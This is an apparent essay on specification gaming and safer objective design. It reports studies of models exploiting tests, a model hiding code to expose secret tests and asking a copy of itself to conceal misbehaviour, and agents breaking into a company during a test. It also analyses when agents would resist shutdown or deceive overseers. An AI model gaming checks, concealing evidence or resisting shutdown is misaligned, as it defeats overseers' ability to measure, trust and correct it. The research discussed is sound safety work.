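The loosest wording told the model both to follow the description and to pass all the tests. No program could do both, so a model that passed the tests had not clearly defied the user. This conflict explains only part of the result, because GPT-5 and o3 still exploited the tests more than 85% of the time when the wording no longer told them to pass the tests. The strictest wording made the user's intention hard to mistake, yet GPT-5 still exploited over half of the tasks in large projects.

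METR's instructions barely affected o3, whereas the strictest wording here cut its rate of gaming by more than half on single functions, possibly because it told the model to stop and explain which tests were wrong instead. In large projects, strict wording reduced GPT-5's rate only modestly, but giving it a command it could use to end the task reduced the rate sharply. The command also worked well with o3, but much less well with Claude Opus 4.1. Some of the gaming may therefore happen because the model has no other acceptable way to finish. The two studies used different tasks, so this is only a plausible explanation.

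When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests from the models, the exploit rate fell almost to zero, but the models also solved fewer of the original tasks. Letting models submit several attempts, with feedback on each failure, raised their average success on the original tasks from 80% to 83% and their exploit rate on the conflicting tasks from 33% to 38%.

### What else a model learns when it learns to game

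MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a model that learned to game its training tasks also began to behave badly in unrelated situations. They had given the model information about ways to exploit programming tasks and then trained it by reward on tasks where those exploits worked. The bad behavior included pretending to share its developers' aims and trying to sabotage code.

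The researchers then repeated the training, this time telling the model that exploiting the tasks was acceptable. The model still learned to exploit them, but the other bad behaviour largely disappeared.

The exploits earned reward in both versions, yet the resulting models behaved differently outside the training tasks. This supports Turner's claim that the reward function alone doesn't determine what a system comes to value. Perhaps a model learns to disregard the user's wishes in general when it games a task against them, but learns only a technique when it has permission. The experiment doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary training, since the researchers supplied the exploits and picked tasks where they worked.

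### How long a task can GPT-5.6 Sol complete?

Gaming can make a model's abilities hard to measure. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the "time horizon" of GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

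METR detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same basic software. For example, the model hid code in its early submissions that revealed the secret tests for the final one. Its time horizon depended almost entirely on how the researchers counted such runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
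| Count them as failures (the usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks can measure |

None of these methods is satisfactory. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on five and fails two. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 60% (three out of five) if we leave out the cheating runs. The 30% is too low if the model could have solved some of the five honestly, and the 60% is too high if it cheated mainly on tasks it couldn't solve.

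Leaving runs out also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust. It relied on other test scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to judge that the model's abilities weren't far beyond those of its rivals. (OpenAI had to approve METR's report before publication, but METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.)

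A later model may be caught cheating less often without cheating less. OpenAI told METR about incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR was reassured that these incidents came to light, and said it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer of them, because those models might have learned to avoid detection.

In August 2026, METR reported on OpenAI agents that had broken into the company Hugging Face during a security test. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scorer worked.

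### Models that push past a target

A model can also pursue more of something when more is worse by every standard, including its score. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested this with goals modelled on the body's need to keep quantities such as temperature near a target level. At each step, a language model chose how much to consume, a random change shifted the level, and the model received a message stating its reward. The reward fell as the level moved away from the target in either direction.

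They tested two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, with ten trials of 100 steps on each kind of task. Both models mostly kept a single quantity near its target. With two independent quantities, they often did well at first and then pushed one of them far beyond its target. In one trial, GPT-4o mini went from moderate overconsumption to adding 5 more units nearly every step:

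| Step | Amount consumed of A and B | A's distance from target | B's distance from target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 and 0 | 4 | 301 |
| 33 | 0 and 25 | 7 | 354 |
| 99 | 0 and 325 | −6 | 10,984 |

The models made a similar mistake when each of two goods gave diminishing returns, so that a balance was best. In one trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku first divided its effort almost equally, but from step 11 it put everything into the first good and ended with 1,076 units of the first and 154 of the second. A hint that balance was important improved the results but didn't remove the problem.

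The models did badly on the literal objective as well as the intended one, so this isn't specification gaming. They also didn't behave like an agent with a target in its utility function, such as the program that kept recounting its 100 clips to make sure it had met its target. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may copy the pattern of their own recent actions, or fall back on maximising a single quantity when a task confuses them.

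The researchers picked the examples above to illustrate the failures, and in some trials the models succeeded to the end. We also can't tell from the experiment how today's much more capable models would do.

### Ignorance, indifference or habit

A model might game its score for at least three reasons. It may lack information about what the user intended, it may have that information but give it no weight, or it may repeat something that worked in training.

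Ignorance explains the boat-racing agent's behavior well because, as METR points out, that agent had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game represented or how people meant to play it. Ignorance is a much weaker explanation for o3's behavior, since o3 could often say afterwards that users would object. But those correct answers don't prove that o3 considered the user's intention when planning, and on some tasks its answers suggested that it had misunderstood.

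If a model were indifferent to what users want, clearer instructions would not change its behaviour. That is close to what METR found with o3, but it doesn't fit GPT-5, which almost stopped exploiting single-function tasks when the instructions were strict. A model might instead give users' wishes some weight, but less than passing the tests. Clearer instructions or an easy way to stop could then change its choice, just as a larger penalty for harming the neighbour made the workshop program trade instead of steal.

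METR leans towards habit as the explanation. The models it tested received no reward for their scores, so it infers that they had learned to cheat in training, where cheating did earn reward, and carried on in a similar setting. Habit would also explain why an agent searched for answers that weren't there. Habit also fits the larger effect on tasks with a visible scorer, if those tasks looked more like the training tasks.

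Habit seems the best single explanation, but it doesn't exclude the other two. A habit of passing tests by any means may amount to indifference in practice, whatever the model says about users when asked. Anthropic's experiment also suggests that learning to game tests can change a model's behavior more widely, depending on whether the model had permission to game them when it learned to. METR also raises the possibility that a model treats some tasks as games in which an unconventional solution is part of the challenge.

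### Do language models have utility functions?

None of these explanations requires a model to have a utility function. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for one by asking 23 language models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They asked about each pair in both orders because a model may favour whichever option comes first.

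They then looked for utilities that would explain the choices. In their method, the utility of each outcome varies randomly around a mean μ with variance σ², and the probability that a model picks x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For example, if the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should pick x about 84% of the time.

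Any behaviour maximises some function of an agent's whole history, but here utility depends only on outcomes, so a model's choices may not fit any utility function. A model that chose at random would have circular preferences for a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, whereas the largest models had them for less than 1%. Larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the average utility of its prizes, as expected utility theory requires. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

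Some of the utilities were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Its choices about money also fitted hyperbolic discounting, which would make it reverse some of its plans as the dates approached. Larger models were less likely to choose futures in which their preferences had changed, much like an agent that uses its current utility function to judge changes to that function. Mazeika and colleagues note that this doesn't show that the models actively resist such changes.

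They could also predict an outcome's utility from the model's internal activity, which suggests that the model contains something like a utility score. But this doesn't show that such a score drives the model's behaviour.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models' preferences affect the quality of their work. They first repeated an earlier choice experiment with seven newer models and found similarly consistent rankings, which predicted 94% of the choices held back for testing. They then asked each model to write essays, funding proposals, reports on technical failures and translations. The prompt said that if the model's work won a competition, a sponsor would pay for a certain outcome, which the model had ranked highly in one version and near the bottom in the other. Other models judged which piece was better without seeing the promised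 outcome.

| Comparison | How often judges preferred the first version |
|---|---|
| Outcome ranked high, against one ranked low | 51.2% |
| Plea for a strong effort, against none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer, against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome, against no outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is no better than chance. A plea for effort improved the models' work, so they weren't doing their best without it, even though a good outcome, funding for treatment at a children's hospital, was at stake either way. Offering a highly ranked outcome also didn't produce better work than offering none. These findings count against explaining the first result as the behaviour of a utility maximiser that did its best in both versions because it preferred even the low-ranked outcome to nothing and effort didn't lower its utility.

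Another objection is that the models may not have believed in the sponsor. The models did worse work when the prompt promised a harmful outcome, so they didn't ignore the promise. However, Zhou and Ackerman picked outcomes that training had probably taught the models to avoid, so a model might react to the mention of harm without expecting it to happen.

Other research on models' choices also gives less support than *Utility Engineering* to the idea of a single utility function. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) studies choices between real tasks instead of statements about hypothetical outcomes, and cites an earlier comparison of the two that found only moderate coherence. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) asks models to judge what a described person would pay for flights, apartments and hotel rooms, and tests whether one set of dollar values can explain all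 the answers. It therefore measures models' estimates of someone else's preferences, and these estimates may be less consistent than the models' own preferences.

A model that chooses inconsistently could still have a stable utility function if it makes mistakes. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore fits a utility function and a pattern of errors together. It assumes that a model is more likely to pick options with higher utility, but sometimes picks completely at random. It compares the preferences from fifteen economic choice tests with those the model shows when it interacts strategically with others. As Armstrong and Mindermann argued about people, the utilities inferred this way depend on the assumption about errors, which can't be confirmed from the choices alone.

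## Can the gap be closed by defining the objective differently?

No known definition closes the gap completely, but several make a badly written objective less harmful. The agent can treat what the designer wrote as evidence of what the designer wanted, and leave some decisions to people. The utility function can penalise the agent for changing the world more than its task requires. The agent can also maximise less thoroughly, or score its actions instead of their results. Each approach reduces performance somewhat and moves part of the difficulty elsewhere, such as into the agent's initial beliefs or the definition of "doing nothing".

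### Treating the written reward as evidence

Designers usually write a reward function with particular situations in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Alice, an engineer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She expects only dirt paths and lawns, so she tests her reward function on those. The robot then comes to lava. Her reward function gives lava an arbitrary score, so the robot may drive into it.

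They propose that the robot should infer what Alice wants from two things, the reward function she wrote and the environment she wrote it for. They assume that she is more likely to write a reward function if it makes the robot behave well in that environment:

P(written reward | true reward, test environment) ∝ exp(β · V)

Here V is the average true reward the robot would earn in the test environment by following the written reward, and β measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to find the probability of each possible true reward. Alice's test environment contained no lava, so a reward function that penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour there as the one she wrote. So the robot can't conclude from her reward function that she doesn't mind lava.

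People interpret each other similarly. If someone says some of the apples are red, we usually infer that not all are, because otherwise the speaker would have said so.

Uncertainty alone doesn't make an agent careful, however. An agent that averages over the possible reward functions behaves exactly as if it were certain of the average. Suppose the workshop program can make 50 clips from steel wire, worth 1 each, or 80 clips from a reel of electrical cable. The owner never tested it with cable, and the program assigns equal probability to a cable clip being worth 3, 1 or −1.

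| Plan | Cable clip worth 3 | Cable clip worth 1 | Cable clip worth −1 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use steel | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | **50** |
| Use cable | 240 | 80 | −80 | **80** | −80 |

A program that maximises the average uses the cable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead had their robot plan for the worst case among a sample of likely reward functions. In the workshop, a program that plans this way uses steel.

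Planning for the worst case makes the choice of zero point matter, which it never does for an ordinary maximiser. If we add 200 to both entries in the "worth −1" column, steel still scores higher in that column. But the worst case for the cable is now 80, while for steel it is still 50, so the cautious program uses the cable. The reward functions therefore need a common reference point. The best one the researchers tried gives the robot's average behaviour in the training environment a value of zero under every reward function.

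### The lava experiment

The researchers tested the method on small grid maps. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and lava covered 5% of the test maps. They counted how often the robot entered a lava square.

In the easiest version, the robot had a separate sensor reading for lava. A robot that took the written reward literally was liable to drive through the lava, while one that used inverse reward design reliably avoided it. In another version, two sensors gave matching readings for every square during training, but in the test, one sensor classified lava as grass and the other classified it as the target. The robot using inverse reward design went to the real target, where the two readings matched.

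The researchers then removed the lava reading and gave the robot 50 numbers for each square, whose typical values depended on the terrain. When the reward was a direct function of these numbers, the robot did about as well as before, even though nobody had told it that lava existed. It did much worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target.

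A cautious robot also avoids unfamiliar things that would have been good. The workshop program, for example, gives up 240 if the owner turns out to love cable clips. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, whose own example is a giant pot of gold, expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be an important part of any solution.

More basically, the robot has to start with a set of possible reward functions that includes something close to the true one. If its sensors measured only the terrain's red, green and blue values, probably no weighted sum of the three would match what Alice wants. Someone has to choose a set that includes reward functions that penalize lava, even though Alice doesn't have to foresee it.

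### Letting the owner decide

An agent that isn't sure what people want can also let them decide. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows when this uncertainty gives an agent a reason to keep its off switch working.

Suppose the workshop program is considering an action that is worth +10 to the owner with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. The program wants whatever is best for the owner, and the owner knows what the action is worth. The program has three options:

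- **Act at once.** The expected value is 0.6 · 10 + 0.4 · (−20) = −2.
- **Switch itself off.** The value is 0.
- **Propose the action and wait.** The owner allows it if it is good and switches the program off if it is bad, so the expected value is 0.6 · 10 + 0.4 · 0 = 6.

Waiting is worth 6 more than the next best option because the owner's decision depends on what the action is worth. If lightning switched the program off 40% of the time, whatever the action was worth, waiting would have an expected value of 0.6 · (−2) = −1.2, and the program would do better to switch itself off. With the owner deciding, the program has a positive reason to leave the switch alone, whereas utility indifference only removes an agent's reason to interfere with the button.

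The gain from waiting shrinks as the program becomes more certain:

| Probability that the action is good | Act at once | Switch off | Let the owner decide | Gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | −2 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 0 | 9 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 0 | 9.9 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that an agent never has a reason to disable the switch if the person always chooses correctly. An agent that is certain the action is good is indifferent between waiting for permission and acting without it, so any chance of human error makes it act. Suppose the owner makes the wrong choice with probability e. If the probability that the action is good is 0.6, the program still waits when e is below about 43%. If that probability is 0.99, the program waits only when e is below about 2%.

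Sometimes the agent is right not to wait. In one example from the research, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

They also model a person who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the agent's beliefs about the value of the action follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from waiting is

σ² · S − |μ| · C

S is the average rate at which the person becomes more likely to allow the action as its value rises, and C is the probability that the person overrules the agent's best guess. The agent therefore has more reason to wait if it is uncertain and the person's choices depend strongly on the action's value, and less reason if its best estimate of that value is far from zero.

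A designer can't solve the problem by making the agent as uncertain as possible, because the agent also has to choose which action to propose. In simulations, the agent was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Making it more uncertain than that gave it a stronger reason to wait but made it less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from.

In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the person first communicates a preference, and the robot uses a machine learning model to estimate the person's utilities from it. If the person is fully rational, the robot never disables its switch. If the person's rationality is limited, the robot keeps its switch only if it is uncertain about those utilities, and even an uncertain robot may still disable it. The paper concludes that designers shouldn't build AI systems on models that ignore their own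 uncertainty.

### When the agent has nothing left to learn

In the off-switch game, the agent can learn what the person wants only by waiting for their decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with another source of information might disable its switch, learn what it needed to know, and then decide for itself.

Yudkowsky and his colleagues consider this a serious objection and call it the problem of fully updated deference. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains it with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The AI doesn't know the colour, but it could ask people and then make the clips, so its uncertainty needn't give it a reason to let them switch it off.

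Suppose the workshop program has drawn the wrong conclusion from the owner's behaviour and values only clips in his favourite colour, which is equally likely to be red or blue. A batch in the right colour is worth 10 to the program, and one in the wrong colour is worth nothing. If the owner switches the program off, he will make a few clips himself in the colour he likes, and the program values those clips at 6.

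| Option | Expected utility for the program |
|---|---|
| Guess the colour and make clips | 5 |
| Let the owner switch it off | 6 |
| Stay on, find out the colour at a cost of 1, then make clips | **9** |

The program lets the owner switch it off only if it can't find out the colour first. In the earlier example, the program could expect 6 by letting the owner decide, and finding out independently whether the action was good would never have been worth more than that. That program's utility was defined as the owner's utility. The objection applies when the agent would still want something different from what people want after learning everything it could.

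The objection is meant to hold even if the difference is 1% or 0.1%, but the size of the difference affects how much the program can gain by resisting shutdown. Suppose the program's final utility for every outcome is within d of the owner's, and the owner could bring about equally good outcomes without it. Then, by the argument about two close objectives, the program can gain at most 2d by resisting, so a small disadvantage to resisting would be enough to prevent it. This is less reassuring if the program is much more capable than its owner, because it could bring about outcomes that the owner can't.

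Stuart Russell, who leads the research centre that developed this approach, replies that the agent would let people switch it off. It starts with weak beliefs about what people want and gradually improves them. Only an agent that had no way to learn more could simply act on its current beliefs.

Russell also rejects the complaint that a rule for learning values just postpones the problem of specifying them. Nobody can guess the square root of a trillion-digit number, but we can write down a method for calculating it and prove the method correct. Yudkowsky agrees that such a rule would almost certainly be much simpler than a complete description of what people want. But he objects that if the rule is wrong, the agent will learn the wrong utility function and then resist shutdown like any other agent.

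I think Russell's reply works as long as the true utility function is among those the agent considers possible. The owner reaching for the switch is then strong evidence against whatever the agent was about to do. But if the designers left the true function out, no evidence can lead the agent to it. The agent's uncertainty protects people least when the rule for learning their values is wrong, which is when they most need the switch.

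In practice, nobody knows how to give a deep learning system this kind of uncertainty. Russell replies that future systems may combine deep learning with methods that are easier to program. Yudkowsky adds that designers don't know how to make a trained system pursue real paperclips instead of a webcam image of them.

### An agent that avoids learning its goal

If an agent becomes dangerous once it has learned its goal, a designer could try to give it a reason not to learn it. *Agents Need Not Know Their Purpose* (Garcia, 2024) proposes an agent whose utility is the score from a hidden function, minus a penalty for what the agent knows about that function. The agent can use the function to score outcomes but can't inspect it, and it forgets each score once it has chosen an action.

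When people correct this agent, they reveal something about the hidden function, which reduces the agent's utility. The agent can avoid this loss by doing what it thinks they would approve of. Garcia argues that this works even if the hidden function is unrelated to what the designers want.

However, the agent could also avoid correction by deceiving people. Suppose gaming the hidden function gives the agent 100 units of utility, honest work gives it 40, and a correction subtracts k. If the agent can hide its gaming with probability P, it does honest work only if (1 − P) · k is above 60. So k must be above 600 if P is 0.9, and above 60,000 if P is 0.999. Garcia notes that some penalty is always large enough unless the agent is certain of success, but the designer has to set the penalty without knowing how good the agent will become at deception. Garcia also acknowledges that the agent's best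 strategy might be to change what people want. No experiment has tested the proposal yet.

### What counts as a side effect?

A designer who can't list everything that matters could tell the agent to disturb as little as possible while it works. The agent's utility is then its reward for the task minus λ times its impact, where λ sets the strength of the penalty and impact is how much the world differs from some baseline.

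The choice of baseline matters a lot. Suppose the workshop program loses 3 for each object whose final condition differs from the baseline. The owner is about to eat his sandwich, and a crate of glass is about to fall off a conveyor belt and break. The program earns 5 if it saves the crate.

| What the program does | Baseline: the starting state | Baseline: the program never acts | Baseline: the program pauses for this step |
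|---|---|---|---|
| Lets the owner eat | −3 | **0** | **0** |
| Takes his sandwich away | **0** | −3 | −3 |
| Lets the crate fall | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| Saves the crate | **5** | 2 | **2** |
| Saves the crate, then pushes it off | 2 | **5** | −1 |

If the baseline is the starting state, the program takes the sandwich away from its owner, because it is also penalized for changes that other people make. If the baseline is a world in which the program never acts, it lets the owner eat. But it saves the crate, collects its reward and then pushes the crate off the belt, because the glass would have broken if the program had never acted.

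The last column solves both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. Once the crate is safe, doing nothing would leave it safe, so the agent loses another 3 for breaking it.

Victoria Krakovna and colleagues use this step-by-step comparison in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), but point out that it still depends on what "doing nothing" means. If it means leaving the steering wheel alone, a self-driving car that did nothing on a bend would leave the road, so the agent gets no penalty for driving off it. Following the road would be a better baseline, but a baseline that works for every task is hard to define.

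### Reachable states and attainable goals

A penalty also needs a way to measure how different two situations are. Krakovna and colleagues use relative reachability, which measures how much harder an action makes it to reach other states of the world. The penalty is the average, over all states s, of

max(0, R(baseline, s) − R(present, s))

R is the reachability of s from the baseline or from the present state, and it is multiplied by a discount factor for each step needed to reach s. Moving a chair has little effect on this average, because the agent can soon move it back. Smashing an irreplaceable vase has a larger effect, because the agent can no longer reach any state in which the vase is whole.

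People care much more about some states than others. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving each state a weight, but then someone has to decide what matters, which the penalty was supposed to make unnecessary.

Turner and his co-authors instead measure what an agent could achieve. In attainable utility preservation, introduced in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), the agent has a set of auxiliary goals besides its main one. It never has to pursue them, but it gets a penalty for changing how well it could:

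Penalty = λ · Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|

Qᵢ is the highest total reward the agent could get for auxiliary goal i after taking action a, or after doing nothing, in state s. (A scale factor, omitted here, keeps the penalty in proportion to the rewards.)

Suppose the workshop program could melt the owner's shelves to make 30 more clips, and its auxiliary goals are to stack boxes and sweep the floor. Without the shelves, its best possible score drops from 10 to 2 for stacking and rises from 10 to 11 for sweeping. These changes of 8 and 1 add up to 9. If λ is 1, the penalty is 9 and the program melts the shelves. If λ is 4, the penalty is 36 and it leaves them alone.

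The penalty applies to gains in ability as well as losses, which matters because many of the dangers in earlier sections came from agents that became more powerful. If the program seized the neighbour's wire-making machine, it would probably get better at many auxiliary goals, so its penalty would rise.

The auxiliary goals in Turner's method don't have to reflect what people want. According to *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, agents on small grids behaved conservatively and still did their tasks even when the auxiliary goals were random. The reasoning is that a designer who discovers a mistake in the main goal will want to replace it. The correction may come too late if the agent has already done something irreversible, such as melting the shelves, but an agent that can still achieve many arbitrary goals can probably achieve the corrected one too.

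The penalty doesn't distinguish harmful effects from intended ones. If the owner wants the program to rebuild the workshop, doing the job well will change in many ways what the program can achieve. The designer therefore has to set λ low enough for the program to do useful work and high enough to prevent harm.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) presents a way to adjust λ while the agent runs, using conformal methods, which are statistical techniques for keeping the rate of errors near a chosen level. Its guarantee about the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes holds after a finite number of steps. This improves on guessing a fixed λ, but it is better suited to frequent, minor harms than to a disaster that would be unacceptable even once.

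### Choosing at random from the better options

Another approach is to leave the objective alone and weaken the maximisation. In 2016 Jessica Taylor proposed an agent called a quantilizer, which starts with a distribution of actions the designer trusts, such as the actions a human worker might take. It ranks them by the literal objective, keeps the best fraction q, and picks one of those at random. With q = 1 it copies the trusted distribution, and as q approaches 0 it becomes a maximiser. A satisficer may take any acceptable option, however strange, but a quantilizer is unlikely to pick an action that is extremely rare in the trusted distribution.

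The expected harm from a quantilizer is at most 1/q times the expected harm from the trusted distribution. The proof is short:

1. Let p(a) be the probability of action a in the trusted distribution, and c(a) the harm it does, which is never negative.
2. The quantilizer discards all but the best fraction q and scales up what remains so that the probabilities add up to 1. No action's probability can therefore be higher than p(a)/q.
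3. Its expected harm is the sum of probability times harm over all actions, which is at most Σ (p(a)/q) · c(a), or 1/q times the original expected harm.

With q = 0.1, for example, expected harm is at most ten times as high as before. The bound holds for every kind of harm, including kinds nobody thought of.

We can try this on the workshop's search for strategies, in which one in 10,000 is a trick that makes the counter show 1,000 without making any clips:

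| Fraction q | Chance of picking a trick | Expected number of clips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 50 |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 95 |
| 0.01 | 1% | 98.5 |
| 0.001 | 10% | 90 |
| 0.0001 | 100% | 0 |

A quantilizer with q = 0.01 does almost as well as possible here, whereas a maximiser always picks a trick. But the owner can't tell from the counter which q is best, because the average count keeps rising as q gets smaller.

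The guarantee depends on how safe the trusted distribution is. If 1% of a worker's actions would cause a disaster, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 may cause one up to 10% of the time. The bound also applies to only a single choice. If the program quantilizes each of ten steps separately, a particular sequence of actions can become up to 10¹⁰ times as likely, so the designer should have it choose a whole plan at once.

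A quantilizer performs worse for the same reason that it is safer. If a worker would think of a brilliant design for a press only once in a billion attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 uses that design at most once in 100 million attempts. This may be acceptable for making paperclips, but it rules out most of what people hope to gain from an agent more capable than themselves.

### Just enough optimisation

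Marklund and colleagues, whose first theorem is about how much information a safe objective may need, also proved a more encouraging result about limited optimisation, which they call Goldilocks' law. Their limited agent chooses a probability distribution P over strategies that maximises

λ · (expected proxy reward) − D(P, P₀)

This λ sets the pressure to optimise. Under P₀, the agent picks at random among the best strategies that someone could choose without any information about the environment or what people want. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far P departs from P₀. At λ = 0 the agent follows P₀, and as λ grows, it concentrates on the strategies with the highest proxy reward.

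Theorem 3 states that, however little information the proxy is allowed to contain, some proxy and some λ above 0 yield higher true value than P₀. The only substantial condition is that the strategies in P₀ sometimes differ in true value. The theorem also assumes finitely many strategies and outcomes.

In the workshop search, for example, if P₀ picks strategies at random and the proxy is the number on the counter, each strategy's probability is multiplied by e^(λ × its count) and then rescaled.

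| Pressure λ | Chance of picking a trick | Expected number of clips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 50 |
| 0.005 | 1.1% | 54 |
| 0.01 | 56% | 26 |
| 0.02 | Over 99.9% | Almost 0 |

A little pressure improves the result, but slightly more ruins it. Even the best result, about 54 clips, is far below the 98.5 that a quantilizer achieved. A quantilizer uses only the ranking of the strategies, so the margin by which a trick outscores the others doesn't matter. The agent in Theorem 3 also responds to the size of the score, so a trick that makes the counter show 1,000 quickly dominates its choices.

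The theorem shows only that a suitable proxy and λ exist. It doesn't provide a way to find them or the size of the improvement, so it is weak support for any particular system. Developers do already use similar limits, though. Marklund and colleagues note that reward training for language models often includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

They accept that such limits reduce how much value an AI system can produce. They suggest instead updating the proxy while the agent works, so that people can respond to what it does and it can ask about outcomes it isn't sure of. This would avoid having to write a complete objective in advance, but an agent that keeps learning what people want may eventually stop deferring to them.

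### Scoring actions instead of outcomes

Marklund and colleagues call objectives that score outcomes consequentialist. They prove Theorem 1 only for objectives of this type. A designer can instead score the agent's actions directly, for example by training it to imitate people. Marklund and colleagues call objectives that score actions deontological.

Suppose the workshop program scores each action by how likely the owner would have been to take it. It won't hang a picture in front of the camera, because the owner wouldn't, so nobody has to foresee that trick and write a rule against it. But it also won't invent a better press unless the owner might have done so. Marklund and colleagues point out that a designer can reward a system for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it. To score the system's actions instead, the designer would need to know which actions were good.

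An action score can also be a bad proxy, as it was for the program that scored its hours at the press. If the score is the owner's approval, the program may learn to choose actions that look good to him, including some he would reject if he understood their effects.

It also matters whether the program adds up its scores over time. If it earns 1 for every approved action and maximises the total, it again has a reason to resist shutdown, and to influence what the owner will approve of in the future. A program that maximises only the score of its present action has neither reason. But it also won't accept a lower score now for a better result later, so whoever sets the scores has to build any long-term planning into them.
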